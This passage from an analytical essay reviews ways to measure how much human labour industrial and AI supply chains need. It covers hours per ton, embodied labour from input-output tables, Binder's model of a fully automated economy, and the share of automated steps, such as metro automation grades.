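The metric can also make a plant look more dependent on people than it is. A second plant might make 100,000 tons a year with fifty people, all of whom sort and label the finished product. It would use five times as many hours per ton as the first plant did at the same output. But if everyone left, its machines might run for weeks while unlabelled goods piled up, so hours per ton would rank the two plants in the wrong order.

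One could in principle estimate F by comparing hours at different levels of output, but industry totals are poorly suited to this because companies can close whole sites. American coal output fell by 24% in 2020, while the hours in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Mining* fell by 30%. Railway output and hours both fell by about 16% that year. Companies probably idled mines and trains along with their crews, which would explain why these figures, taken at face value, imply that neither industry has any fixed hours. Records from individual plants would be more useful, but the owners hold them.

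Companies tend to automate the easiest work first, so the last hours of human work are probably the hardest to remove. But BLS counts every hour equally, regardless of skill. An hour of sweeping therefore counts as much as an hour spent restarting a furnace, although the furnace work may be the only one of the two that the plant needs to run next week.

Voestalpine's mill at Donawitz in Austria needs 14 employees to make 500,000 tons of steel wire a year, while a similar output in the 1960s would have needed as many as 1,000. Perry's article takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal editorial that drew on Bloomberg. The current staffing works out to roughly three minutes of work per ton. This is good evidence that machines have taken over nearly all the routine labour of making wire, but very weak evidence that the mill could run with nobody, since the editorial doesn't describe what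 the 14 people do or what happens when they are absent. The figure also presumably excludes the labour needed to make the steel that the mill turns into wire.

### Contractors, repair firms and head offices

Hours per unit can also fall when the same people do the same work for a different employer. If the ten-person plant transferred its four mechanics to an outside repair firm and they kept working at the plant, its own employees' hours per ton would fall by 40%, but the plant would still need ten people.

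BLS takes most of its data on hours from a survey of establishments (individual workplaces). Eldridge, Pabilonia and Stewart (2021) explain that output data also come from establishments, so the two are more likely to match. That is a good reason to use the survey for measuring productivity. But a mechanic who services a plant while on a repair firm's payroll counts towards the repair firm's industry, and the plant's payment to that firm appears as a purchased service. The BLS handbook lists greater use of purchased services among the things that can raise an industry's labour productivity.

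BLS also publishes multifactor productivity, which divides output by a combination of labour, capital, energy, materials and purchased services. Replacing employees with contractors no longer automatically counts as a gain, because the contractors' fees are an input. Multifactor productivity can grow much more slowly than labour productivity. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that it grew by only 0.6% a year in iron and steel mills in the ten years to 2007, down from 2% a year in the ten years to 1999. It is no substitute for hours per unit, however, because it also rises when mills save electricity.

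Coal is unusual in that the size of the gap is visible. The National Mining Association (2025) notes that its figure for tons per miner-hour excludes contractors. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Mine Injury and Worktime Quarterly Statistics* has separate tables for mine operators and contractors, and *Number of Employee Hours Reported by Mine Operators and Independent Contractors* puts ten years of these hours side by side. Operators' hours at coal mines barely changed, from 183.7 million in 1997 to 181.9 million in 2006. Contractors' hours rose from 32.6 million to 44.1 million. Combining these with EIA's production figures gives:

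| Tons per hour, excluding office staff | 1997 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' hours only | 5.93 | 6.39 | +7.7% |
| Operators' and contractors' hours | 5.04 | 5.14 | +2.1% |

Including contractors removes almost three quarters of the apparent improvement. Some of them may have been building new mines rather than running existing ones, so the second row could slightly understate the improvement. But it seems to reflect more closely how many people coal mining needed.

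Contractors worked about one in six hours at coal mines in the first quarter of 2025. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Number of Contractor Injuries, Injury-Incidence Rates, Average Number of Employees* gives a preliminary figure of about 4.1 million contractor hours at underground and surface coal mines. Its matching table for operators, *Number of Operator Injuries, Injury-Incidence Rates, Average Number of Employees*, shows about 20 million hours at the bituminous mines that produce nearly all the coal.

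Figures for labour hours can also leave out office staff. EIA has included their hours only since 1998, which makes the long-term improvement in coal look slightly smaller than it was. In American statistics, a head office on its own site has a separate industry code, so its staff are not counted with the mines or mills they manage. This omission hardly matters when testing whether a plant could run unattended for a weekend, but it may matter a great deal over several months, because office staff order the spare parts.

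The more serious problem with this metric is that it can leave out maintenance workers. A plant that has automated its routine operation and contracted out its repairs will report very few labour hours, even though it may need the repair firm within days.

### What the metric does well, and who publishes it

Hours per unit still has an advantage over robot density, because a company cannot improve it by buying robots that sit idle, which neither add output nor reduce hours. To make the figure misleadingly low, a company would have to outsource work, close weak sites or change the product. Other data can sometimes reveal all three, as they do for coal.

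High values are also more informative than low ones. If a ton of some material takes ten hours of work, people are almost certainly still doing much of the production, even if better machines exist elsewhere. A high value is therefore useful evidence about deployed machines, although it doesn't show which of the ten hours are indispensable.

The American data are free and cover many individual industries. BLS publishes annual figures, and by June 2026 it had 2025 values for coal-mining hours and steel productivity, but its railway index stopped at 2024. It also publishes quarterly productivity figures for manufacturing, with hours taken mainly from a monthly survey of employers. The most recent output figures are partly extrapolated because the full annual data arrive later. EIA is slower and released its annual coal tables for 2024 in November 2025. The mine safety agency reports hours every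 quarter.

Different agencies' figures for the same industry agree reasonably well. For 2023, BLS counted about 4% more coal-mining hours than EIA's productivity figure implies, and for 2000 the gap was 11%. Errors of that size could easily hide a few years of slow automation, though not a tenfold change.

None of these agencies covers China, which makes more than half of the world's steel. China reports its steel and coal output in tonnes, so the difficult part of building a comparable series would be counting the hours worked in each industry, including those at private firms and contractors. An undercount of workers like the one behind the IFR's original robot density figure for China would understate Chinese factories' dependence on labour by a factor of almost three.

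## Labour embodied in the whole supply chain

Direct hours per unit exclude the work that a plant hands to outside firms. Embodied labour includes it by adding the hours worked by the plant's suppliers, and by their suppliers, to the hours worked in the plant.

Tracing the supply chain by hand would never end, because the chain loops back on itself. Power stations need machinery, and the factories that make it need electricity. Economists handle this loop with input-output tables.

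### What an input-output table records

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. As Binder explains, statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. For example, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses two tables for each year: a "use" table of the products each industry buys as inputs, and a "make" table of the products each industry sells. It needs both because an industry can sell more than one product. Dividing an industry's purchases of each input by the industry's output gives the amount of that input used per unit of output, such as the ore or electricity used per unit of aluminium. These amounts form a matrix called A, with one column for each industry.

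An industry's recipe, meaning the inputs it needs per unit of output, changes slowly enough to be useful for some years. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used his input-output method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

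### From recipes to hours

The total labour in a product is the direct labour plus the labour embodied in its inputs. Written for all industries at once, this is λ = l + λA, which rearranges to

λ = l(I − A)⁻¹

Here l is a row of numbers giving the direct hours per unit in each industry, and λ is the matching row for total hours. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 marks an inverse, the equivalent of dividing.

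An economy with only two industries shows how the formula works. A unit of electricity takes 1 hour of direct labour and 0.3 units of machinery. A unit of machinery takes 5 hours and 0.1 units of electricity. If E and M are the total hours in a unit of each,

E = 1 + 0.3M

M = 5 + 0.1E

Substituting the second line into the first gives E = 2.5 + 0.03E, so E is 2.5 ÷ 0.97, or 2.58 hours. M comes to 5.26 hours.

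Adding up the labour one step at a time along the chain gives the same answer. The power station's own work takes 1 hour, and making its 0.3 units of machinery takes 1.5 hours. Generating the electricity for that machinery takes 0.03 hours, and making the machinery for that electricity takes 0.045 hours. All later steps together add about 0.002 hours.

Now suppose the power station becomes completely automatic and needs no more machinery than before. Its direct labour falls from 1 hour to zero, but E falls by only 40%, to 1.5 ÷ 0.97, or 1.55 hours. Hours per unit, measured at the station, would be zero even though the rest of the supply chain still needed workers.

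Embodied labour also includes work done by contractors. If the original station moved 0.4 hours of its labour to a repair firm, its direct labour would fall from 1 hour to 0.6, but E would stay at 2.58 because the repairs would appear among its purchases.

Zero embodied labour means much more than zero direct labour. Hours can't be negative, so if the table is complete, λ can be zero only when nobody works in any industry that the product draws on, however indirectly. But real tables are far from complete, and values above zero are much harder to interpret.

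### Jobs behind American infrastructure

The official American figures count jobs instead of hours. Each column of the tables in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* shows how many jobs a million dollars of one industry's product generates, directly and indirectly, across all industries.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) withdrew these tables on 6 February 2026. According to its *Errata*, some of the underlying input-output files had the wrong percentage for value added, the revenue an industry has left after paying for its inputs. If that share is wrong, the shares for inputs are probably wrong too, and the inverse in the formula spreads the error to every product that uses them. BLS promised corrected tables with its next employment projections, which came out on 27 August 2026, according to its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*.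 It is unclear whether the corrected tables came with them.

In about 2019 the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, used an earlier edition of the BLS tables to estimate employment multipliers for 179 private industries. The table below shows some of them, in jobs per million dollars of final sales, to give a rough idea of the proportions. The last two columns are calculated from EPI's figures.

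| | Direct jobs | Supplier jobs | Total | Suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 5.29 | 80% |
| Natural gas distribution | 0.99 | 4.52 | 5.51 | 82% |
| Water and sewage | 0.67 | 10.46 | 11.13 | 94% |
| Wireless telecommunications | 0.50 | 4.71 | 5.21 | 90% |
| Rail transport | 2.64 | 4.27 | 6.91 | 62% |
| Truck transport | 5.01 | 5.42 | 10.43 | 52% |
| Coal mining | 1.27 | 4.19 | 5.46 | 77% |
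| Iron and steel mills | 0.81 | 5.01 | 5.82 | 86% |
| Petroleum and coal products | 0.22 | 2.08 | 2.30 | 90% |
| Semiconductors and other components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 5.71 | 48% |
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 10.25 | 47% |

On these figures, automating every job at the power companies would remove only a fifth of the jobs needed to supply their electricity, counting the whole supply chain. Steel mills look close to running without workers when measured in labour hours per ton, but they account for about one in seven of the jobs needed to produce their steel.

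Counting suppliers also makes industries look much more alike. Direct jobs in the table vary by a factor of about 25, but total jobs vary by a factor of less than five. Making chips seems to depend on people almost three times as much as generating power does when only direct labour is counted, but the difference shrinks to 8% for total labour. The 8% figure isn't reliable because dollars aren't physical units, but the large gap in direct labour clearly reflects where the work takes place more than how much of it there is.

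EPI's water figures may not be typical of the sector, because its table covers only private industries and local governments run most American water systems. EPI doesn't explain why water has so many supplier jobs.

Totals like these could give a first estimate of the headcount that Cotra would like someone to track. At 5.29 jobs per million dollars, $100 billion of electricity would involve about 529,000 jobs, 106,000 of them at power companies. Repeating the calculation for everything bought for AI production, from chips to buildings, would give a total for the whole supply chain. That total would count the people who now take part, which could be far more than the chain needs.

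### Multipliers that make good headlines

EPI's larger totals include jobs that have nothing to do with running infrastructure. EPI is estimating how a factory closure affects employment, so it adds "induced" jobs, such as those in restaurants where the workers eat and in public services that their taxes pay for. It estimates that a durable-goods factory with 1,000 workers supports 7,441 other jobs, of which only 2,891 are at suppliers. The rest are induced and would not be needed if the workers left for good.

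The induced figures also look unreliable. EPI treats construction both as an industry and as a group containing only that industry, so its two tables should match. Both give 88 supplier jobs for every 100 direct jobs, but one gives 138 induced jobs and the other 90.

The choice of base can also change what the multiplier appears to show. The Economic Policy Institute gives its figures both per million dollars of sales and per 100 direct jobs, and electric power has 399 supplier jobs for every 100 direct ones. If power companies automated half of their own jobs and nothing else changed, the multiplier would double to about 798 per 100. Electricity would seem more dependent on people, even though total jobs per million dollars of sales would fall from 5.29 to 4.76. Robot density has the same weakness because it is also measured per worker.

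Inflation affects figures per million dollars, so BLS also produced its tables in constant 2017 dollars. A series meant to show automation should use the constant-dollar tables.

### Machines that nobody counts

The most damaging gap in the standard tables is that they usually leave machinery out of an industry's inputs. National accounts usually treat a turbine as an investment because it lasts for many years, so the inputs listed for electricity include fuel, spare parts and legal advice but not the turbine.

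In the two-industry example, this would delete the 0.3 units of machinery. The embodied labour in electricity would be 1 hour instead of 2.58, and after automation it would be zero, even though people would still work in the machinery factory.

EPI tries to correct this weakness in the BLS tables. It assumes that replacing the capital goods each industry wears out costs as much as the share of the industry's output that goes to the owners of capital. It assigns 40% of this amount to construction and 60% to equipment manufacturing, then uses the BLS tables to estimate the jobs involved. The supplier jobs in the table above include these.

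The correction is probably too large, because the owners' share includes profit as well as wear. The clearest sign is EPI's estimate that companies licensing out patents, trademarks and similar rights have 4,375 supplier jobs for every 100 direct ones, the highest ratio of any industry in its list. These companies need very little construction or machinery, but nearly all of their revenue goes to the owners of the rights, and the method seems to treat that revenue as if it were spent on buildings and equipment.

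A better correction would use records of the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If D is a matrix of the capital goods worn out per unit of output, the formula becomes

λ = l(I − A − D)⁻¹

This adds the missing labour but combines work that a system needs at very different times. A power station may need fuel this week and a new turbine in twenty years, and an hour of work on either counts the same. In the target quantity N(S, T), the turbine labour should count only when the running time T is long enough for the turbine to need replacing. Leaving out the labour of making machinery could be reasonable for a test that lasts a month, but not for arguments about AI systems that have to survive indefinitely.

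Old materials pose a similar problem. Input-output tables include the labour of collecting the scrap that mini-mills melt, but not the past labour that made the iron in it.

### Suppliers in other countries

A table for one country doesn't show how many hours foreign suppliers work. A 2017 copy of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Employment Requirements Matrix* lists both "domestic" tables, which leave out the jobs behind imports, and tables without that restriction. The tables that BLS withdrew in 2026 were all domestic.

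Domestic tables can show a fall in labour when production has only moved abroad. Suppose the power station in the example starts to import all its machinery, and the foreign factory takes 15 hours per unit instead of 5. The domestic figure for electricity falls by 61%, from 2.58 hours to 1. If the foreign economy otherwise has the same recipes, the total labour, domestic and foreign, more than doubles to 5.5 ÷ 0.97, or 5.67 hours.

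The American multipliers may already contain some of this error. Among EPI's manufacturing industries, the four with the fewest supplier jobs per million dollars are petroleum and coal products, communications equipment, computers, and semiconductors. All four buy heavily from abroad. We would expect this pattern if the multipliers left out foreign suppliers, though high product prices could also explain some of it.

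Multi-country tables give every industry in every country its own row and column, so the chip industries of Taiwan and the United States have separate entries and labour hours. The formula stays the same, and researchers call the result a labour footprint. Only multi-country tables make much sense for chip-making, because no country makes all the machines, chemicals and wafers that a leading factory uses.

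The wider coverage comes with less detail. The OECD's inter-country tables have 45 industries, against 402 in the detailed American tables, and they put chips in the same industry as computers and optical equipment. Statisticians also have to reconcile trade records, because one country's reported exports often don't match its partner's reported imports. Calculating a footprint requires employment data from every country in the chain, so undercounting workers in China would make products all over the world seem less dependent on people.

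### Dollars and broad industries

The formula concerns physical quantities, but input-output tables record money. If every buyer pays the same price for machinery, that price doesn't affect the result, because doubling it doubles what power stations spend on machinery but halves the hours of labour per dollar of machinery.

The table assigns the same hours of labour to every dollar spent on a product, which causes errors when buyers pay different prices for it. An aluminium smelter usually pays much less for a kilowatt-hour than a household does, so each dollar buys more electricity and the table understates the power-station labour behind aluminium. Binder argues that the American tables are detailed enough to track the underlying kilowatt-hours and tons closely. That seems plausible for steel, but less so for semiconductors, where the same money might buy a large box of simple components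 or one advanced processor.

Figures for broad industries also obscure differences between plants. EPI's figures for electric power combine generation, transmission and distribution, so they average control-room work with line repairs after storms, and coal plants with solar farms, which need quite different inputs. If the solar farms could run for months without workers and the coal plants couldn't, the industry's embodied labour would not show this difference.

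The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) provides the American data free when it has them online, and an older release covered every year from 1997 to 2022. That makes embodied labour one of the few metrics that could show a long trend for the whole supply chain. But BLS scales its yearly tables from detailed ones that the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles only every five years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also updates its annual input-output statistics each September. A fall in embodied labour between two of the five-year tables may therefore reflect changes in employment and output more than any new information about who buys what.

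### Which of the hours matter

Embodied labour has a more basic problem that even perfect data would not fix. It totals the hours worked but does not measure whether those hours could be dispensed with.

Embodied labour overstates the need for people when it includes work that is needed only because other people are working. A mining company buys canteen meals, office space and payroll software, and the hours spent supplying these count towards the labour embodied in its ore. If machines replaced the miners, the company could stop buying all three.

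Embodied labour can also understate that need. Suppose the automated power station stays as it is and the machinery factory automates 99% of its work, so that a unit of machinery takes 0.05 hours instead of 5. The labour embodied in electricity falls by 99.4%, from 2.58 hours to about 0.015. But if the remaining work is aligning a bearing that no machine can align, production of new machinery still stops when the person who does it leaves, and electricity production stops once the old machinery wears out. Embodied labour misses this because it adds up the labour behind every input, while the loss of one input that no other can replace is enough to stop production.

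Direct hours per unit have the same fault. Including suppliers' labour makes it worse in one respect, because a few indispensable people are harder to notice among half a million workers than among ten. But the matrix shows which industries a product draws on, so an analyst can see where to look for these people.

### Binder's self-copying economy

Binder has used the American tables to estimate how fast an economy could grow once machines do all the work. His result is easy to misread when used as a guide to dependence on people.

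The calculation adds a second set of tables, which record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. In an economy with a single product, the fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ b

where a is the share of output that production uses up as materials, d is the share that replaces worn-out capital, and b is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. If an economy uses 40% of its output for materials and 10% for replacements, half is left over to build new capacity. If it needs $0.75 of capital to make $1 of output a year, it can grow at 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 67% a year, and doubles in roughly a year.

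With hundreds of industries, a, d and b become matrices. The calculation uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. Robots and computer chips replace workers, as two more kinds of capital that the economy has to produce.

Binder finds that an automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Even with construction delays, doubling would take well under two years, and the growth rate would hardly change if robots and chips were ten times as expensive. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels at today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results.

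These are growth rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder estimates that, starting from today's mix, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Present economies grow so much more slowly because labour is limited. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building factories faster would achieve little today because nobody would be available to staff them.

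But Binder's result assumes that the economy can run without human workers, which is what a metric would have to detect. The formula for embodied labour starts from l, the hours that people work now. Binder's formula for growth has no such term, because he has already replaced those hours with machines. If American factories turned out to need twice as many repair workers as the records show, Binder's economy would have to build more robots and would grow slightly more slowly, but it would still run without people.

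Binder states the assumption openly and defends it separately. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that the hardware is good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built structures under water and performed surgery by remote control. This is fair evidence that machines can do skilled physical work under competent control. Lee thinks cost and durability will limit the use of robots, and the evidence is weaker on those points, because people paid for these machines where no cheaper worker could go and other people kept them in repair. Binder also says that current AI systems are not close to the level he assumes. A yearly doubling is therefore a forecast about a possible future economy and does not measure how close the present one is to running without human workers.

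### What his tables could add to a metric

Binder's method could still improve a measure of embodied labour. Its capital tables would supply the matrix D that the BLS figures lack and replace EPI's rough assumption that all capital income goes into new buildings and machines. They would also give a first estimate of how soon each industry would need new equipment, although accountants' depreciation rates include obsolescence as well as physical wear.

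Embodied labour is usually calculated for products that people buy, while an AI population would need the output of Binder's self-copying economy. If x is the output of each industry in that economy, multiplying x by the present direct hours l gives the human work the economy would need at today's level of automation. Researchers could update this figure whenever new employment data came out, and it would fall only when industries that matter to AI production used less labour. Sector sizes from the same tables could also serve as weights in a composite index.

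A more ambitious version would calculate growth using only production methods that already work without people. At present the result would presumably be no growth, because at least one essential input, such as mined ore, would have no such method. Output would last only as long as stocks and existing machines did. If the calculated growth rate rose above zero, the modelled economy would be close to self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense.

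The labour embodied in a supply chain can be calculated, but the data needed to tell how far the chain could run without workers do not exist. An input-output table shows how much an industry pays its workers, and a companion table can show how many hours they work, but neither shows which parts of the work machines already do alone. The tables also treat every input as required in fixed proportion to output, so in the model a power station would stop for lack of advertising as readily as for lack of transformers. Someone would have to go through the chain one process at a time to decide which inputs are essential and which processes can run unattended.

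## The share of supply-chain steps with no human involvement

Going through a supply chain one process at a time would produce a different kind of figure, the share of steps that no person works on:

step share = steps with no human involvement ÷ all steps in the chain

Unlike robot density, the step share includes automation by pumps, conveyors and control software as well as robot arms. A share of 100% also has a clear meaning, because no step in the chain would be left for a person to do. Values below 100% are much harder to interpret, because they depend heavily on how far back the chain is traced, what counts as human involvement, and how finely the work is divided into steps.

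### Drawing the chain

Suppose machines at a small waterworks take water from a river, screen out debris, add a chemical that makes the dirt clump, let the clumps settle, filter the water, disinfect it, pump it to a tower and test its quality. People deliver the chemicals and repair the equipment. Eight of the ten steps are automated, so the share of steps with no human involvement is 80%.

This list leaves out the power station, the chemical factory and the mines that supply them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, had the same difficulty separating the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably take over the many small tasks further up the chain. That forecast may be right, but a researcher still has to decide how far up the chain to count steps.

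One workable rule would be to choose a running time and include only the steps whose output the chain would need within it. For a running time of one month, the waterworks' list would include delivering chemicals but probably not making new pumps.

### What counts as involvement

The best-known scale for classifying a step has ten levels and comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea machines. At level 1 a person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the person what it did, and at level 10 it decides and acts without giving the person any say.

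These levels describe only who makes the decisions, so a pump with a level 10 controller may still need a mechanic to replace its bearings.

Factory engineers have scales that also cover physical work. *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* (2008), by Jörgen Frohm and colleagues, gives each task two scores from 1 to 7, one for how automated its physical work is and one for how automated its information and control are. Driving screws with a power tool while following instructions on a screen gets one score for the tool and another for the screen. An engineer could score repairs the same way, but would have to remember to list them as a task.

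Turning automation levels into a share of steps requires a cut-off, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Averaging the levels would be worse. A chain with half its steps at level 1 and half at level 10 averages 5.5, about the same as a chain where computers propose every action and people approve it, but only the first chain has steps that might run without people.

To measure how far infrastructure can run without people, a step should probably count as automated only if nobody acts on it, on site or remotely, during the chosen running time, even for repairs.

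### Driverless metros

Metros have a public and unusually detailed classification of this kind. *Automated metros*, a page by UITP, the international association of public transport operators, explains that the grades of automation, from GoA0 to GoA4, depend on which basic functions of running a train are assigned to staff and which to the control system. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the standard's list of twelve functions in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). The share of these functions assigned to the control system can serve as a small-scale measure of the share of steps without human involvement.

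| Grade | Staff on the train | Functions assigned to the system | Share of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, running by sight | 0 | 0% |
| GoA1 | Driver | 2 | 17% |
| GoA2 | Driver | 3 | 25% |
| GoA3 | Attendant, no driver | 6 to 9 | 50–75% |
| GoA4 | None required | 11 or 12 | 92–100% |

The share at GoA3 is a range because either staff or the system may control the doors, protect people at the platform edge and check that the train can safely leave. Gurnik, Matowicki and Novak (2026) say the GoA3 attendant is there for emergencies, doors and helping travellers. The GoA2 figure is also debatable because the regulator's table leaves acceleration and braking to staff, although GoA2 trains usually drive themselves between stations. Counting that function as automatic would raise the share to 33%.

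GoA4 operation can still need staff, although Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*, part of a French engineering reference work, describes it as driving "with no human intervention or supervision". The regulator's table allows staff in a control centre to handle emergencies, and its guidance describes several tasks for staff. If a door is still blocked after a set number of attempts to close it, it stays open until an authorised person resets it. If a train brakes for an obstacle, someone has to find the cause, record how it was resolved and authorise the train to continue. If a train fails and can't return under its own power, staff may have to walk to it along the track. If unattended running stops for more than 24 hours, a train without passengers has to travel the whole line before normal service resumes.

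The twelve functions also leave out most of the work of running a railway. They cover what drivers, attendants and signallers used to do, but not repairing track, servicing trains or supplying power. A line could therefore score 100% and still employ a large maintenance department.

Some of this human work, however, exists only because metros carry passengers. A railway that carried ore for machines would have no bags caught in its doors and nobody to evacuate, but it would still have stalled trains, slippery rails and worn-out switches. It would therefore be closer than a metro to running without human workers, though probably not by much.

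Classifying steps by whether a person is present can also overstate how many need staff. Community of Metros, a benchmarking group for metro operators, describes 2015 research that found some lines built to GoA4 had attendants on every train anyway, for example to provide customer service. The researchers called this "Attended GoA4".

### Where one step ends

Even with an agreed definition of automation, the step share depends on where one step ends and the next begins. A waterworks with eight automated steps out of ten scores 80%. If an engineer divides the automated step "filter the water" into ten smaller automated steps, such as opening a valve, measuring the pressure and rinsing the sand, the score rises to 89% (17 of 19) without any change to the plant.

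If the engineer splits the repairs into ten steps instead, the share falls to 8 out of 19, or 42%. Merging the eight automated steps into one step called "treat the water" gives 1 out of 3, or 33%.

Control software already lists every valve movement in an automated process, while a mechanic's job sheet may just read "fix pump". Someone who builds the list of steps from existing documents will tend to divide automated work more finely than human work, and so raise the share without intending to.

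Keeping the list of steps fixed helps track one chain over time, because the share then changes only when someone reclassifies a step. A fixed list doesn't make two chains comparable, and it eventually stops matching the chain. For example, a steel industry that switched to melting scrap would no longer have an ironmaking step.

### Steps or hours

Weighting each step by the hours of human work it took before automation fixes the splitting problem. Suppose the waterworks used to take 100 hours of human work a day, with 5 hours in each of the eight steps that are now automated and 30 hours in each of the other two. The automated steps account for 40% of the original work. Splitting the filter step into ten leaves the figure at 40%, because the ten parts still add up to 5 hours.

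Weighting steps by human hours requires figures from before the steps were automated. Automated steps take no human hours now, so weighting by current hours would make their share zero no matter how much work machines did. Some steps, such as printing a modern chip's circuits, have never been done by hand, so they have no earlier hours to use.

Transport researchers already measure tasks by time instead of counting them. A study of transit automation from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimates how each use of automation would change the time each task in a job takes, and uses those estimates to calculate the effect on staffing. *D38.9 Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, reports timings for each sub-task of driving trains remotely and extrapolates the savings to four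 real-world scenarios. In some, the savings were large because staff no longer had to travel to the train. In others, remote driving needed additional staff, or investment where the track had manual switches, and the benefit could disappear. A list of steps based on the old way of working would not include the work of those additional staff.

A plant's automation rate can differ from the share of workers it has cut. According to 闫 (2026), in *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China*, an 80% automation rate allowed the air-conditioner maker Gree to cut the workforce on one 480-metre assembly line from over 70 people to 20, a reduction of a little over 70%. The article doesn't explain what the 80% measures.

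Counting steps and weighting by hours would give opposite answers in the future that Lee expects, where people do only the last small part of each job. If every step in a chain were 99% automated and one person at each step did the rest, the strict step share would be 0% and the hours-weighted share 99%. The 99% figure is the better guide for predicting wages or output, but 0% is much closer to the truth for predicting what happens when the people leave.

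### When one step is missing

A supply chain can still depend on human workers when machines do nearly all of its steps. Suppose machines do 99 of 100 steps, and a person does the last one, delivering disinfectant to the waterworks. If that person leaves, the water stays safe until the stored disinfectant runs out. That may take a day or three months, depending on how much is stored, but the share of steps with no human involvement is 99% in either case.

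Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do tasks here and there and nobody is sure how irreplaceable they are. The share of steps with no human involvement would be very high throughout that period, but it would do little to settle that question.

Even a step share of 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because automated steps break down. If a chain has n steps and each has a probability p of running for a week without help, and the failures are independent,

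chance that the whole chain runs for the week = pⁿ

If a supply chain has 100 independent steps, and each has a 99% chance of running for a week without human involvement, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over four weeks, it falls to about 2%. For the whole chain to have a 90% chance of getting through one week, each step would need a weekly reliability of about 99.9%.

Splitting a step into smaller ones does not change the result for the whole chain here, provided that someone re-estimates the probabilities. If a step with a 99% chance of running becomes ten smaller steps, each of those must have a chance of about 99.9%.

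The 37% figure is based on steps failing independently. If failures tend to happen together, for instance because one power cut stops many steps, the chance that everything keeps running is higher. If all 100 steps always fail together, it is 99%.

Spare capacity matters at least as much. If two plants can each do the work of every step, and each plant has an independent 99% chance of running for the week, a step fails only when both plants do, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The whole chain's chance of running then rises from 37% to 99%. Stocks have a similar effect, since a two-day breakdown does no harm if the next step has a week's supply. So 37% is probably too low for a chain with many suppliers and full warehouses, though it may be about right for a chain with neither.

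Tesla tried to automate almost all production of its Model 3 and ran into repeated problems. According to CleanTechnica's *Dark Factories* (2025), the company was close to bankruptcy when it reached high volume, which it did only after giving much of the line back to people. That change reduced the share of steps with no human involvement.

### Maps of the AI supply chain

Calculating this share for AI would start with a map of its physical supply chain, such as Globaia's online atlas, *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*. The atlas has 109 nodes, 213 dependencies between them and 384 cited sources. It arranges the nodes in ten layers, from raw materials such as quartz and tin, through energy, refining, machine tools and chip-making, up to AI services. It classifies each dependency as material, equipment, design, power, data or service.

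The atlas doesn't appear to record labour. Globaia says it stores each node's layer, country and coordinates, a description with sources, the date of the last check and a confidence rating, but mentions no field for how many people work there or how much of the work machines do.

Its risk score also leaves out labour. A node gets 30 points for being a bottleneck, 25 for having a sole supplier, 15 for geographic concentration, and fewer for signals such as export controls. The machines that print the finest chip circuits, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, get 80 points from four of these signals, before a bonus for the number of products that depend on them. The score reflects whether a supplier could fail, so a plant that needs 5,000 workers would get the same score as an otherwise identical plant that needs none.

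Still, the atlas would be a good framework for a reliability estimate. It marks 32 nodes as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The argument from spare capacity may not apply at those nodes, so it would be most useful to find out what people do there first.

Globaia's 109 nodes would be a poor denominator for a step share because a node may be a single type of machine or a company as large as Nvidia. Globaia also lists 394 individual sites behind the nodes, but 161 of those are chip factories, so a count by site would give chip-making about two fifths of the weight. A count of nodes also leaves out the 213 links between them, where people may do much of their work, moving goods and installing machines. If all the nodes ran without people and none of the links did, the step share would be 100% for the nodes alone and 34% for nodes and links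 together.

Cotra proposes a research project that would supply the missing information on how much of the supply chain runs without people. It would assess how physically automated power production and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, are now, then map what people and robots do across the rest of the chain. She says that if robots don't take over more of these tasks within a few years, she will conclude that things are moving more slowly.

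This seems the most defensible use of the step share, because it compares a chain with its own past and could use a fixed list of steps. But counting steps can't give the headcount that Cotra also wants to track, so researchers who interview plant managers about each step should also ask them for headcounts.

The main obstacle is probably the cost of surveying several hundred sites, most of them privately owned.

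### Dark factories

Without such a survey, most public claims about steps without people are about "dark" or "lights-out" factories. The engineering company Siemens defines a dark factory as one that requires no on-site personnel, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. Companies and journalists often use the term for factories that are much less automated.

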